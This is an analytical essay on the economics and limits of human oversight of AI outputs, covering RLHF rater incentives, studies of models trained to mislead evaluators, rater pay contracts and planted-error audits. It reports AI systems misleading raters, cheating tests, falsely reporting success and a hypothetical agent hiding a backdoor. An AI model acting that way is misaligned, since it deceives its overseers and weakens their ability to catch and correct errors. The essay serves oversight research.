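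Better instructions weren't enough either. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best models with downloadable weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

This argument is about incentives, and the paper supports it more with theory than with measurements of how much a change in scoring would help. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But invented facts persisted in the newest models of 2025. It is hard to say how fast they are declining, partly because common tests for them "have struggled to gain traction" among developers, according to the 2025 edition of the AI Index, an annual survey of the field that Kalai and colleagues quote.

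Human raters can create the same incentive as a test to guess rather than admit ignorance. In Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, crowdworkers penalized refusals much more than factual errors. Admitting ignorance is not quite the same as refusing, but neither gives users the information they asked for.

A calculation, again only an illustration, shows how checking and scoring depend on each other. Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being right, and a rater gives it one point unless they notice an error. If raters notice 20% of errors, roughly the crowdworkers' rate for ordinary answers, a guess scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82 points on average. "I don't know" would need more than 0.82 points to be the better choice, and few raters would score an unhelpful answer that high. If raters have time to notice 95% of errors, a guess scores only about 0.15 on average, so a modest reward for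 honesty is enough. But if "I don't know" gets no points, guessing still scores higher, however much the developer spends on checking.

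## Does training against hurried raters produce errors that more effort cannot catch?

A wrong guess that gets past a rater earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training makes the model produce more answers like it. The errors that survive are the ones raters miss, and training can replace a flaw that was easy to catch with one that takes more effort to find.

Suppose a chatbot that rescales recipes makes 100 mistakes in every thousand answers. Ninety are plain, such as an ingredient list with four eggs instead of five, and hurried raters catch 80% of them. The other ten are hidden. For example, the list has five eggs but a later step uses only four. Raters catch 10% of these. In a very simple picture of training, each round removes the mistakes that raters catch and leaves the rest:

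| Rounds of training | Mistakes left | Share that are hidden | Share the same raters would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 73% |
| 1 | 27 | 33% | 57% |
| 2 | 12 | 69% | 32% |
| 3 | 8 | 91% | 16% |

A falling catch rate doesn't prove that training has done harm. The raters work just as carefully at the end as at the start, but their catch rate drops from 73% to 16%. Over the same three rounds the chatbot improves, and the number of mistakes that get past the raters falls from 27 per thousand answers to fewer than seven.

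The result is much worse if the chatbot can't do the task. If it can't multiply by 2.5, it will keep making 100 mistakes, and training can only change what they look like. If the mix of plain and hidden mistakes shifts as it does in the table, the number raters miss rises from 27 to 84.

This selection raises τ in the formula d(t) if the remaining flaws take longer to find, and lowers m if the checker would miss more of them even with unlimited time.

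Even when only τ changes, longer checks catch a smaller share of flaws after training than before. In the earlier mix of five-minute and 500-minute flaws, fifteen-minute checks caught 58%. If training removes every flaw those checks catch, 93% of the remaining flaws are 500-minute flaws, and hour-long checks catch only 18% of all the remaining flaws.

This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result for raters who see only part of what a model did. A rater's score equals the true value of the behavior, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. Suppose an honest coding agent is worth 8 but scores 7 because some of its good work is out of sight. An agent worth 6 can beat it with a score of 9 by keeping its failures out of sight, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. An agent worth 7.5 can also beat it by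 putting so much effort into displaying its work that raters give it the full 7.5, which the paper calls overjustification. Whenever the behavior that raters score highest isn't the best one, it must involve at least one of the two. The theorem covers only the highest-scoring behavior possible, and real training may stop well short of that.

### People's judgments before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in real people's judgments. The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Jiaxin Wen also led the later experiment on training without human labels.

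In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. The stories were about 5,000 tokens long, or a little under 4,000 words. The researchers trained two versions of the model. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

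In the programming task, the model wrote short programs to solve difficult puzzles. Each puzzle came with 34 tests on average, but the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest. Wen and colleagues chose this rule after a pilot study in which people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other's, so it was a reasonable imitation of a quick human check.

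The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. They used 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Unlike Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, these evaluators were paid more for correct verdicts. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while students earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a confident mistake.

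The table shows the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, and the share of all verdicts that were mistaken:

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Mistaken verdicts before | Mistaken verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
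| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model's training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. More lenient evaluators would have accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones. The share of mistaken verdicts also rose, reaching 58.5% in one case, which is worse than random guessing.

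After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more coherent and seemed better supported. The faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that students wrote.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Students spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 seconds before training, and wrote slightly more tests. But the limit was 600 seconds, so they had almost no time left. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, though reading the story at an ordinary pace would take about fifteen minutes. We can therefore learn very little from these results about what an extra hour of checking would do.

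More effort could also have caught all of these errors, because the researchers needed to know the right answers to count the mistakes. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the answer to each reading question, and the full set of tests exposed each faulty program. The study therefore shows at most that training made errors harder to catch in three or ten minutes, not that it produced errors that no amount of effort could catch.

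Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the model by rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. False positives rose much less in these versions, and accuracy improved. This suggests that the weak check, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the study tested ordinary RLHF. Their critique later appeared in ICLR's 2026 blog track. They had planned to build on the study, and when they reran the reading task with the general reward model, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained model picked the same letter for about 98% of questions, and the published starting model already answered "B" 88.5% of the time. These results made them suspicious,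 so they checked the code and found two serious faults.

The reward model scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right, not for being true.

The model in training saw very little of the story either, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model mostly can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to write persuasive answers.

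Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, showing the full story to both models. Since Llama 2 can't take in such long texts, they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% after training. The training curves in their appendix show a larger gain, from 36% to 70%. The model apparently learned to use a truthful strategy when one was available.

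In their next test, they put both faults back but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy fell to roughly chance level, as they expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the two faults alone caused the pattern. The change of model or of instructions must have mattered too, and they didn't test which.

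Their definition of the problem is also narrower than the original one, because they looked for cases in which the reward rises and accuracy *falls*. That excludes a model whose arguments grew more convincing while its accuracy stayed at chance, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the repaired model's remaining errors more convincing. They also didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model or redo the programming experiment. They had a tight academic budget, and each training run took eight high-end processors about three days. They examined the code for the programming experiment and found that it cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suspect the limit encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read.

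They agree that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, both in theory and in products that companies trained on users' reactions. They also find the risk plausible for future models. But they doubt that the study shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF with paid raters.

### What is left of the result?

The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, because people who judge outputs in practice don't see everything either. This is a fair defense of restricting the reward model, which resembles a rater who hasn't opened the story. It doesn't explain why the model in training shouldn't be able to read the story either. The published study mentions neither restriction.

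The reading task doesn't really test the effect of hurried raters either, because the task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit. Training went wrong because the reward model lacked information that the evaluators later had.

So the rises of about 24 points on the reading task are poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about the special case where a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check its answer. This happens, for instance, when the question is about an obscure person's birthday and the rater doesn't look it up.

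The programming result holds up better. The reward imitated a hurried check, and most of the puzzle descriptions were complete. The same rise in false positives did not appear when the model was trained to pass every test, which suggests that shortened descriptions and the limit on program length did not cause most of the rise, assuming the researchers kept both in place. But the evidence comes from only ten students. Nine of them made more mistakes after the model's training, and the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

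Training may also have selected for convincing errors in the repaired reading experiment. The model was wrong on 51% of questions before training and 28% after. Suppose the false positive rate rose as it did in the original study, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Evaluators would then have accepted wrong answers to 24% of all questions before training (0.51 × 0.467) and 20% after it (0.28 × 0.702). The remaining errors would be harder to catch, but evaluators would accept slightly fewer of them in total. This is the milder outcome in the recipe example, where training removes more errors than it disguises.

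### Would more time have helped?

Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task, so their results fit both the budget view and the degradation view. On the programming task, evaluators rejected 70% of the faulty programs before training and 52% after it, both with ten minutes. Suppose that before training they would have caught every faulty program eventually. In the formula, the drop could mean that the average time to find a flaw, τ, rose from 8.2 to 13.6 minutes. It could equally mean that τ stayed the same and the ceiling, m, fell from 100% to 74%. The two explanations make very different predictions for longer checks:

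| Time per program | Before training | After, if flaws take longer to find | After, if the ceiling fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 70% | 52% | 52% |
| 20 minutes | 91% | 77% | 67% |
| 60 minutes | almost 100% | 99% | 74% |

If flaws only take longer to find, raising the limit to about sixteen and a half minutes restores the original catch rate. That would be a modest bill, and the budget view would be right about this task. If the ceiling fell, about a quarter of the faulty programs get past these evaluators however long they look, and the developer needs different checkers or different tools. (The calculation treats every rejection as a flaw found, although some students probably rejected programs on a hunch.)

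An experiment could tell these apart by varying the time limit both during training and afterwards:

1. Raters judge programs with limits of ten minutes, thirty minutes and two hours. Both the model and the reward model get everything the raters see.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set of labels.
3. New evaluators judge programs from the starting model and the three trained copies, again with each of the three limits.
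4. A full set of tests shows which programs are faulty, so the researchers can count both missed flaws and false alarms.

The budget view predicts that the copy trained on two-hour labels makes fewer errors than the others, and that two-hour checks catch most of those that remain. The degradation view predicts that longer checks in training mainly produce errors that longer checks also miss. The number of missed errors matters more here than the catch rate, which can fall simply because the easy errors are gone.

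The final judging of 250 programs from each of the four models would take about 2,700 hours, 18 times as long as Wen and colleagues' human study. At $50 an hour, it would cost about $133,000. The training labels would cost about another $290,000 if one label for each of the 2,165 puzzles in their training set were enough. That is a lot for an academic group but very little for a company that spends $1 billion a year on human data.

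Newer studies with people cover parts of this design. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time available. People with sufficient time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of the material they read. But even with sufficient time, those who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on trustworthiness, compared with 44% for those who had no model, so access to a model can cancel some of the benefit of extra time. Nobody had trained a model against these people's judgments, however, so the study shows the effect of extra time before training has selected for answers that raters approve.

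*EduPanel* (2026) provides some evidence that checkers miss small errors more often than large ones. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, 41% of those off by three, and 29% of those off by two. Training against such experts would therefore tend to leave the small errors. These do little harm in a rating, but a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is also easy to overlook and can do serious harm.

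### Training for outputs that are easier to check

Training can also help the checker if the developer rewards outputs for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to reach correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

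A perfect answer key doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Training rewarded only correct answers, so the model had no incentive to mislead anyone. But training didn't reward readability either, so the answers became harder to check.

The researchers then trained a much smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the small one found convincing. They also trained the larger model to produce wrong solutions that would fool the small one, and used these to make the small model harder to fool. Over several rounds, contractors judged the solutions meant to be correct more quickly and accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and far more of them were correct.

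That supports the budget view, because developers can apparently lower τ through training as well as raise it. But the easily checked model was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Kirchner and colleagues also relied on known answers to train the small model and, like Wen and colleagues, kept the time limit fixed.

A developer can also change what the checker hears. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life", across five experiments. In one experiment, a single AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it, right or wrong, as a stand-in for RLHF, in which people judge one model's case. Accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. When two copies of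 the AI argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Hearing the wrong answer attacked evidently helped people, although the debaters had not been trained against these judges and might be harder to judge if they had.

### Research that nobody can mark

All of these experiments need an answer key. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, is about work that has none. It discusses plans to have AI agents do alignment research, including the research used to decide whether the next AI system is safe. Much of this work consists of judgments that human reviewers get systematically wrong, such as how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts honesty in use.

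They argue that training on reviewers' approval concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the agents aren't sabotaging anything.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, and reviewers don't think to look for these. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents produce more research than people do, so reviewers have less time for each piece. In the formula, unfamiliar mistakes raise τ or lower m, and a larger volume of work reduces t.

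Bowkis and colleagues expect that better training for reviewers, interfaces that point to the important decisions, and structured discussion will improve human judgment too little, because they consider it "fundamentally limited". If it does have such a limit, spending more on the same kind of review won't be enough. They support this claim with cases like the luminiferous ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed in without good evidence. Physicists eventually abandoned the ether after new experiments and a new theory, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong verdict on an AI system's safety could cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct it.

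Their paper offers an argument without an experiment, but they suggest two ways to test it. Researchers could use tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for other people, or research problems whose answers came out after the AI's training data cutoff. Either would provide the missing answer key, and researchers could then vary the time limits as in the programming experiment.

They also concede that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. In their examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on such tasks in 29% of samples. Anyone can expose a false report of success by running the program. If human checks had shaped these models as strongly as the argument assumes, such reports should have been among the first errors to disappear.

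## Why does careful checking cost more to buy when errors become rare?

Even when a check is easy, such as running a program to see whether it works, raters will do it only if it seems worth the effort, and it seems less worthwhile as the model improves. A rater who reviews recipes from a chatbot that gets one in five wrong will often find mistakes. If the chatbot gets one in a hundred wrong, the same rater can approve every recipe without reading it and be right 99% of the time.

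Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their work, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company may then rationally delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

A few lines of algebra show why. Suppose a careful check costs the rater c in time and effort, the model makes errors at rate ε, and a careful rater finds and corrects a share d of them. The developer pays w whenever the final answer is right. A rater who approves everything expects w(1 − ε), while a careful one expects w(1 − ε + εd) − c. Care pays only if

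w ≥ c / (εd)

With c = $5 and d = 0.8, this gives:

| Error rate | Pay needed per right answer | What an idle rater would expect per item |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $31.25 | $25.00 |
| 5% | $125 | $118.75 |
| 1% | $625 | $618.75 |
| 0.1% | $6,250 | $6,243.75 |

The errors are equally easy to see in every row. Pay rises because nearly all of it rewards the rater for the model being right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same free-riding effect in investment, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

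Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, find the same relationship in a more general model, where raters can choose any level of effort and each additional unit of effort finds fewer errors. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of right answers, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

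The paradox can't explain why Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed factual errors, because those errors were common and the workers earned a flat fee. It is more of a risk for a developer whose models make fewer errors and who tries to reward workers for careful checking.

### How much depends on the contract

The developer could pay raters only for the errors they catch. At a 1% error rate the bonus still has to be $625, but a careful rater earns it on only 0.8% of items, so the expected cost is $5 per item. It stays at $5 however rare errors become, because an idle rater now earns nothing. Someone has to confirm that each reported error is real, or raters will report imaginary ones, but confirming an error is usually easier than finding it.

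The rater's income comes to depend heavily on luck. If $5 pays for ten minutes, a careful rater has about a one-in-seven chance of earning nothing in a 40-hour week. At a 0.1% error rate, the rater would earn nothing in more than four weeks out of five. Few people would accept that without a regular wage or a much larger bonus, and either would raise the cost above $5.

Yin and colleagues also prove more broadly that no payment rule based only on whether final answers are right can avoid the paradox. This result doesn't cover a bonus for catching errors, which also depends on whether the model's original answer was wrong. The proof also assumes that a single rule must work at every error rate, so a developer that roughly knows the rate can do better. Suppose it pays $1,865 for a batch of 200 items if every final answer is right, and nothing otherwise. At a 1% error rate, a careful rater gets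 the whole batch right 67% of the time, and a rater who checks nothing does so 13% of the time. Checking therefore raises the rater's expected pay by about $1,000, which is what checking the batch costs the rater. The developer expects to pay about $6.25 per item, compared with $624 when it pays for each right answer separately.

Under this contract, careful raters would also lose most of a week's pay a third of the time. At a 0.1% error rate, the batch would have to be about ten times as large. The developer also needs to know whether all 200 answers are right, and if it knew that, it wouldn't need the rater.

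More elaborate bonuses also have drawbacks. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that adjusting bonuses to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but it also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

### What if the bonus stays the same?

A developer that doesn't raise its bonus as the model improves will get less checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much effort to put into verifying AI output, and whose gain from verifying is proportional to the AI's error rate. It suggests modeling the chance of finding an error as the same kind of curve as d(t) with a ceiling of 1.

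Suppose errors take five minutes to find on average, the rater's time is worth $30 an hour, and each catch earns $50. A rater who looks for exactly as long as it pays will behave like this:

| Error rate | Minutes per item | Share of errors caught | Errors let through per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.9 | 75% | 50 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 50% | 50 |
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 1% | 0 | 0% | 10 |

As the model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the rater checks less, by exactly enough that just as many errors get through. Below 5%, the rater doesn't check at all, so any further drop in the error rate reduces the errors that get through by the same amount.

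If a check is all or nothing, more errors can get through when the model makes fewer of them. Suppose a rater has to read an output for ten minutes before finding anything, and then catches 80% of errors. If the rater's time is worth $30 an hour and each error caught earns a $50 bonus, reading is worthwhile only when more than 12.5% of outputs contain an error. At an error rate of 13%, the rater reads everything and 26 errors per 1,000 outputs get through, but at 12% the rater stops reading and all 120 get through.

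Economists described the general problem before chatbots were common. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) studied firms that weigh an AI's decisions against the need to motivate a person to gather information. A better AI can sometimes be bad for the firm because the person makes less effort (Stanford GSB, 2020).

Some evidence also suggests that people behave this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But they still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

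### Planting errors

A developer can restore the incentive by adding errors on purpose. Yin and colleagues propose inserting wrong outputs into a share ρ of the rater's items and paying a bonus only when the rater corrects one. In the pancake example, someone changes five eggs to four in a correct recipe. As long as raters can't tell planted errors from real ones, they have to check everything to earn the bonus.

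The bonus for catching a planted error must be at least c/(ρd), which doesn't depend on the model's own error rate. With one planted error in every ten items, the minimum is $62.50. A careful rater earns it on 8% of items, so the expected cost is again $5 per item, but the rater is paid about ten times as often as they would be for catching real errors at a 1% error rate. The planted items produce no useful labels, which raises the cost to about $5.56 per real item, plus the cost of making the planted items.

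Planted errors also show how much raters miss. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions see only the errors their reviewers catch, so fewer reported errors could mean a better model or lazier reviewers. If raters catch half of the planted errors and report real errors in 0.4% of items, the true error rate is probably about 0.8%, provided real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

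To plant an error, the developer has to know the right answer. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering a good output or reusing the model's past mistakes. These past mistakes look natural, but the supply is limited and includes only mistakes that somebody caught. Many RLHF comparisons are also about tone or style, where errors are hard to plant because the choice is a matter of taste.

The plants must also be realistic, because raters who recognize every plant at a glance have no reason to check anything else. Suppose raters can recognize half of them this way. Only about one in nineteen of the remaining items is then a plant, so the bonus has to rise from $62.50 to $118.75 to keep raters checking those items. The developer also pays that bonus for the obvious plants, which take no effort to spot, so the expected cost more than doubles, to nearly $11 per item.

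Yin and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem in work like proofreading, where finding an error takes much more effort than correcting it. A planted error can then be easier to fix than a real one, as long as it is just as hard to find. When the answer is a measurement, the developer has to change it by a moderate amount, because a careful rater may reasonably accept a tiny change and a large one is too obvious.

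In tests on survey and protein data, the method matched the precision of other approaches at roughly 70 to 80% lower cost. But these tests relied on an assumption about how raters' effort responds to pay, so they don't show whether real raters would respond as the theory predicts.

Giving raters only the outputs most likely to be wrong also raises the error rate they see. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 1,000 answers, and seven of them are among the 100 answers it is least sure of. Checking only those 100 costs $500 and catches 5.6 errors on average, or about $89 per catch. Checking all 1,000 costs $5,000 and catches eight. Checking only the uncertain answers is good value if the model's confidence is a reliable guide, but nobody checks the other three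 errors, which are in answers the model was more confident about.

Cachon also recommends making inspection faster or easier, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*. The required bonus is proportional to c, so a tool that halves the time a check takes also halves the bonus.

### Do people overlook rare errors even when they try?

Research on visual search suggests that even a rater who makes the effort catches a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, contrary to the assumption so far. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Finding targets was the whole task, so the higher miss rate looks more like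 a limit of attention than a response to pay.

If the same were true of raters, d would fall from 0.93 to 0.70 and the required bonus would rise by about a third, far less than the fiftyfold increase from errors being fifty times rarer. But a bigger bonus may not restore raters' attention, whereas planted errors might, because they make errors common again. It is uncertain how far the result carries over from pictures to long pieces of text.

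People may also grow less alert as they get used to relying on AI. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which AI systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, these people were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Checkers can also lose skill when errors are rare. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn from handling an AI's failures and get rusty on the cases they leave to it. If handling one failure adds as much skill as skipping one case removes, workers must do 83% of cases themselves to stay in practice when the AI fails 20% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. These percentages depend heavily on the assumed rates of learning and forgetting, but under any such rates the required share rises as failures become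 rarer, because a more reliable AI gives workers less practice.

### Do rarer errors need less checking?

An obvious reply is that rarer errors also do less harm in total. Consider a rater who always checks carefully for a plain $5 per item, with no incentive problem at all. At a 20% error rate, this rater catches an error in every 6.25 items, at a cost of $31.25 each. At 1%, it takes 125 items and costs $625. The cost per catch has risen twentyfold, but that may not matter. If each error that gets through does $100 of harm, these are the combined costs of checking and harm for 1,000 items:

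| Error rate | Check everything | Check nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% | $5,200 | $1,000 |

At a 1% error rate, the developer should stop checking, and everyone is better off than when the model was worse and raters checked everything. In that case, a rising cost per caught flaw is a sign that the model has improved, not that oversight is failing.

The reply fails when the remaining errors are severe. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an error that does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 per item, and a careful check costing $5 would prevent $80 of it. But if the developer pays raters for right answers, it has to offer $62,500 per item to make that check worthwhile for them. It would rationally skip the check, even though the harm prevented is worth more than the $5 cost. A developer can avoid this by paying raters for the errors they catch or by planting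 errors, if it can find raters who will accept the terms and planted errors that resemble the one it fears.

Long delegated tasks may already produce errors of this kind. Danjou, in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, reports on a Microsoft Research study in which leading models of early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds of editing. The errors were "sparse but severe". The study measured damage by having models make an edit and then reverse it, and comparing the result with the original, so the 25% figure doesn't predict how much damage ordinary use would cause. But a reader who finds a document correct nearly everywhere has little reason to keep looking for a rare, severe error.

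Naito points out that total harm can also rise while the error rate falls if people use the model much more. The developer pays for the checks, while much of the harm may fall on users, so a check that is worthwhile for society may not be worthwhile for the developer.

The reply also assumes that errors are accidental. A coding agent that deliberately put a backdoor into one program in 10,000 would have a very low error rate, but a single backdoor in the right program might be enough to achieve its goal.

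## Is checking growing costlier relative to producing, and does training depend on that ratio?

Careful checking is expensive when errors are rare, even if the outputs stay the same. On the degradation view, the larger problem is that the outputs are changing. Models are producing more work, and longer work, at a falling price, while people read about as fast as they did in 2022. If that continues, the checking ratio will keep rising, and the missed eggs in the pancake recipe are an early example of a problem that gets worse every year.

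### Cheap production and scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this worry into an economic model. They give every task two costs. One is the cost of having a machine do it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

"Knowledge" here includes both public knowledge and a company's private data. If computing power and knowledge both double, the cost of automating a task falls to a quarter. The other is the cost of having a person check the result:

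cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn how something turned out. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a startup. Experienced people shorten the wait because they can often foresee the outcome, but they also charge more. If a specialist checks twice as fast as a generalist for three times the wage, each check costs 50% more.

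Catalini and colleagues assume that machine labor grows in proportion to computing power, so a company can get more of it by buying chips. Human time is fixed, and experience comes only from practice. An expert who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge the work of a hundred running at once. The supply of experts may even shrink, because companies that automate entry-level jobs also remove the practice that future checkers need. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

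They also offer an economist's version of the easy-verification explanation. They think chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short bits of code were the first AI products to spread widely because people could check the outputs in seconds.

In the model, machine work counts as productive only if automating the task costs less than a person's wage and checking it costs less than the most anyone would pay for a check. Suppose there are 100 equally important kinds of task:

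| Situation | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Both | Share of automated tasks that people can afford to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 60 | 30 | 75% |
| Automation gets cheaper | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63% |
| Experts also lose practice | 80 | 45 | 40 | 50% |

When automation gets cheaper, the number of automated tasks that nobody can afford to check rises from 10 to 30, but the number that people can afford to check also rises, from 30 to 50. As long as wages stay the same, cheaper automation can't reduce the second number, because it only adds automated tasks. That number falls only if checking becomes more expensive or people become less willing to pay for it. So the pessimistic conclusion depends more on the claim that experts lose practice than on the falling price of computing.

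Catalini and colleagues also assume one spending limit for every task, but a company that pays $20 to check a $100 job might well pay $2,000 to check a $10,000 job. If spending on checks grows in proportion to the value of the work, long tasks can stay affordable to check. They also count waiting as a cost, since whoever approves a piece of work is responsible for it until it's clear whether the work was good. That makes sense for an investor, but a rater can count the eggs in a recipe without waiting for someone to cook it.

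Part of their conclusion also follows from how they define verification. Once a program can do a check, for instance by running a test on some code, they count that check as machine labor. "Verification" then covers only the checks that people alone can do, so it is limited by human time. How much work that leaves is an empirical question that can't be settled with their equations.

Spending more on checking may also have economy-wide side effects. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing power from useful work to chasing a score, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. Verification makes diversion less attractive to each agent. But if every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. Because the agents care partly about profit, this restores some of their incentive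 to divert. Pinter finds that more verification doesn't necessarily leave people better off if firms keep the same AI capacity, but a small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can. Proponents of the budget view may therefore need to specify where the extra money comes from, although this result depends on agents weighing profit against their score as Pinter assumes.

### Can volume overwhelm reviewers before difficulty does?

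Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of writing a plausible scientific paper used to keep out a lot of careless work before any reviewer saw it. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers much easier to check. Reviewers can keep up only while the time per paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within the time they have. If 1,000 reviewers can each spare 60 hours a year, they can give 12 hours to each of 5,000 papers, but only six hours to each of 10,000.

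Ma doubts that better AI will solve this by itself. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but someone has to apply a better checker to each paper separately. Companies that sell fake papers can also keep using cheap, unreliable models. Ma proposes that authors record their claims, evidence and assumptions in a linked diagram, so that readers don't each have to reconstruct the argument from the prose. Like Kirchner and colleagues' training for readable math solutions, this makes producing work a little harder so that checking it is easier. Ma's proposal exists only as a prototype so far.

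A journal has to deal with whatever people submit, whereas an AI developer can choose which outputs to send to raters. The developer's engineers are in a position more like the journal's. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They argue that the volume of this work could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too difficult for experts to understand. This problem would remain even if Hubinger is right that people can still follow what models do.

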